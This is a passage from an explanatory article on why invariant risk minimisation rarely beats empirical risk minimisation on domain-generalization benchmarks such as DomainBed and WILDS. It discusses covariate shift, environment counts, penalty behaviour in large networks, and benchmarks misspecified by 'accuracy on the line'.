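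A high benchmark score may not reflect performance in a new environment, because a model pretrained on the web has probably seen many cartoons and sketches. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) lists the unrestricted use of pretrained weights as one defect of the standard protocol, since it could leak information about the test data.

### Possible reasons for the ties

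ERM and IRM share a solution under covariate shift, where the label's dependence on the full input does not change across environments. Ahuja and colleagues point out that images labelled by people may contain no anti-causal features. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz likewise thought that the environments in their datasets, apart from Colored MNIST, probably do not affect the true relation between image and label.

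*NICO++* (2023) estimated both covariate shift and concept shift (a change in the relation between image and label) for several benchmarks. Its own dataset had the least concept shift, which the paper presented as a merit. By this measure, PACS, VLCS, DomainNet and Office-Home all have more, so they may not be pure cases of covariate shift. The estimates are hard to interpret, though, because no photograph is also a sketch, so one cannot compare how the same image would be labelled in the two environments.

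Covariate shift from human labelling also cannot explain all of the WILDS results. IRM did not beat ERM on OGB-MolPCBA, whose labels come from biochemical tests, or on PovertyMap, whose labels come from surveys of household wealth.

ERM can satisfy the invariance constraint even when the relation changes across environments, if each input reveals its environment. Suppose every image in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST had a corner mark that identified its environment. When the digit bit is +1 and the colour bit is −1, the average label is −0.50 in the first training environment and −0.14 in the second. A model trained with ERM could use the mark to output the right average for each environment.

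This predictor gives the average label for every complete input, so no further adjustment could improve it in either environment. It meets IRM's constraint with the lowest possible risk, so IRM would choose it too, even though it relies on colour. In PACS and DomainNet, the style of the picture can serve as the mark. This argument assumes plenty of data and a flexible model, but it suggests that very different environments do not always help IRM. The environments need to differ in how features relate to the label while still sharing some inputs.

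Five of DomainBed's seven datasets provide two or three training environments, far fewer than the linear theory requires when there are many spurious dimensions. But IRM also lost on WILDS datasets with thousands of environments. Amazon has 5,008 reviewers in its training set, Py150 has over 5,300 code repositories, and OGB-MolPCBA has over 40,000 groups of structurally similar molecules.

Dividing a dataset into so many environments leaves few examples in each, which makes the penalty noisy. A shortage of environments therefore can't be the whole explanation for the results on these datasets, but the results don't show how IRM would do with many large environments.

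A network that fits all its training data makes the IRMv1 penalty almost zero, so IRM should behave like ERM. This is plausible in DomainBed because the ResNet-50 is large enough to fit the training data. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz varied the size of the network only for ERM, so their results cannot confirm it.

All four explanations predict ties, and none easily accounts for a fall from 29.9 to 8.2 on RxRx1. If the penalty were merely useless, careful tuning should have found a weight low enough to do no harm. The weights in the search were probably too high, or the penalty interfered with learning useful features. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) argues that standard evaluations do not reveal which factors cause poor performance, and proposes a way to split the error into components. A single accuracy score cannot distinguish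 a network that kept a spurious feature from one that failed to learn the invariant feature.

### Benchmarks on which spurious features do no harm

Invariant and empirical risk minimisation can also tie because relying on spurious features does not lower accuracy on the test data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this is true of most popular benchmarks. They point to a pattern called "accuracy on the line", in which, across many models, higher accuracy on data like the training data goes with higher accuracy in the new environment. If relying on spurious features did serious damage in the new environment, one would expect the opposite, because it would raise the first accuracy and lower the second.

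Colored MNIST can illustrate both cases, using one model that predicts from colour and another that predicts from the digit. Colour predicts the wrong label for 15% of the pooled training data, and only its error rate at test time varies.

| Colour error rate at test | Colour model, training environments | Digit model, training environments | Colour model, test | Digit model, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
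| 20% | 85% | 75% | 80% | 75% |
| 25% | 85% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 85% | 75% | 10% | 75% |

In the first row, colour has become less reliable and the colour model has lost accuracy, but it still beats the digit model. On a benchmark with this test environment, ERM would beat a method that had removed the spurious feature perfectly. Salaudeen and colleagues call such a benchmark misspecified for measuring robustness to spurious correlations. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold.

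A drop in ERM's accuracy, which WILDS required of its datasets, is therefore not enough to show that removing spurious features would help. Accuracy can fall for other reasons, such as blurred images or unfamiliar animals. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this work, reports that the team examined datasets from both DomainBed and WILDS and found that many were misspecified. It contrasts these datasets with a medical example in which a model learned to recognise a collapsed lung from the chest tube that doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Such a model could miss patients who have not yet been treated.

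Accuracy on the line can also hide failures within a test set. Suppose colour predicts the wrong label for 5% of one half of the test images and 40% of the other half. The colour model averages 77.5% and still beats the digit model's 75%, although it reaches only 60% on the second half. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of test images on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. Some of these groups contained more than half of the standard test set. A search like this could find such a group by chance, but the images in each group had a recognisable theme, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

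The misspecification argument weakens the evidence against IRM but adds none in its favour. When IRM ties with ERM on a misspecified benchmark, we cannot infer whether IRM removed a spurious feature, because removing one would not have raised the score. A developer can still conclude that IRM is not worth the trouble on data that change in the same way. If researchers keep only the benchmarks on which accuracy on the line fails, they will have selected the problems that are hardest for ERM. If IRM won on those, we would learn what it can do, but not how often ordinary applications need it.

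Neither DomainBed nor WILDS contains a natural dataset on which IRM's penalty reliably beats ERM. CivilComments comes closest. Salaudeen's team found harmful spurious correlations in it, according to the Stanford HAI article, but IRM's advantage there came from the extra minority examples. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for more test cases in natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can change the relation between a feature and the label.
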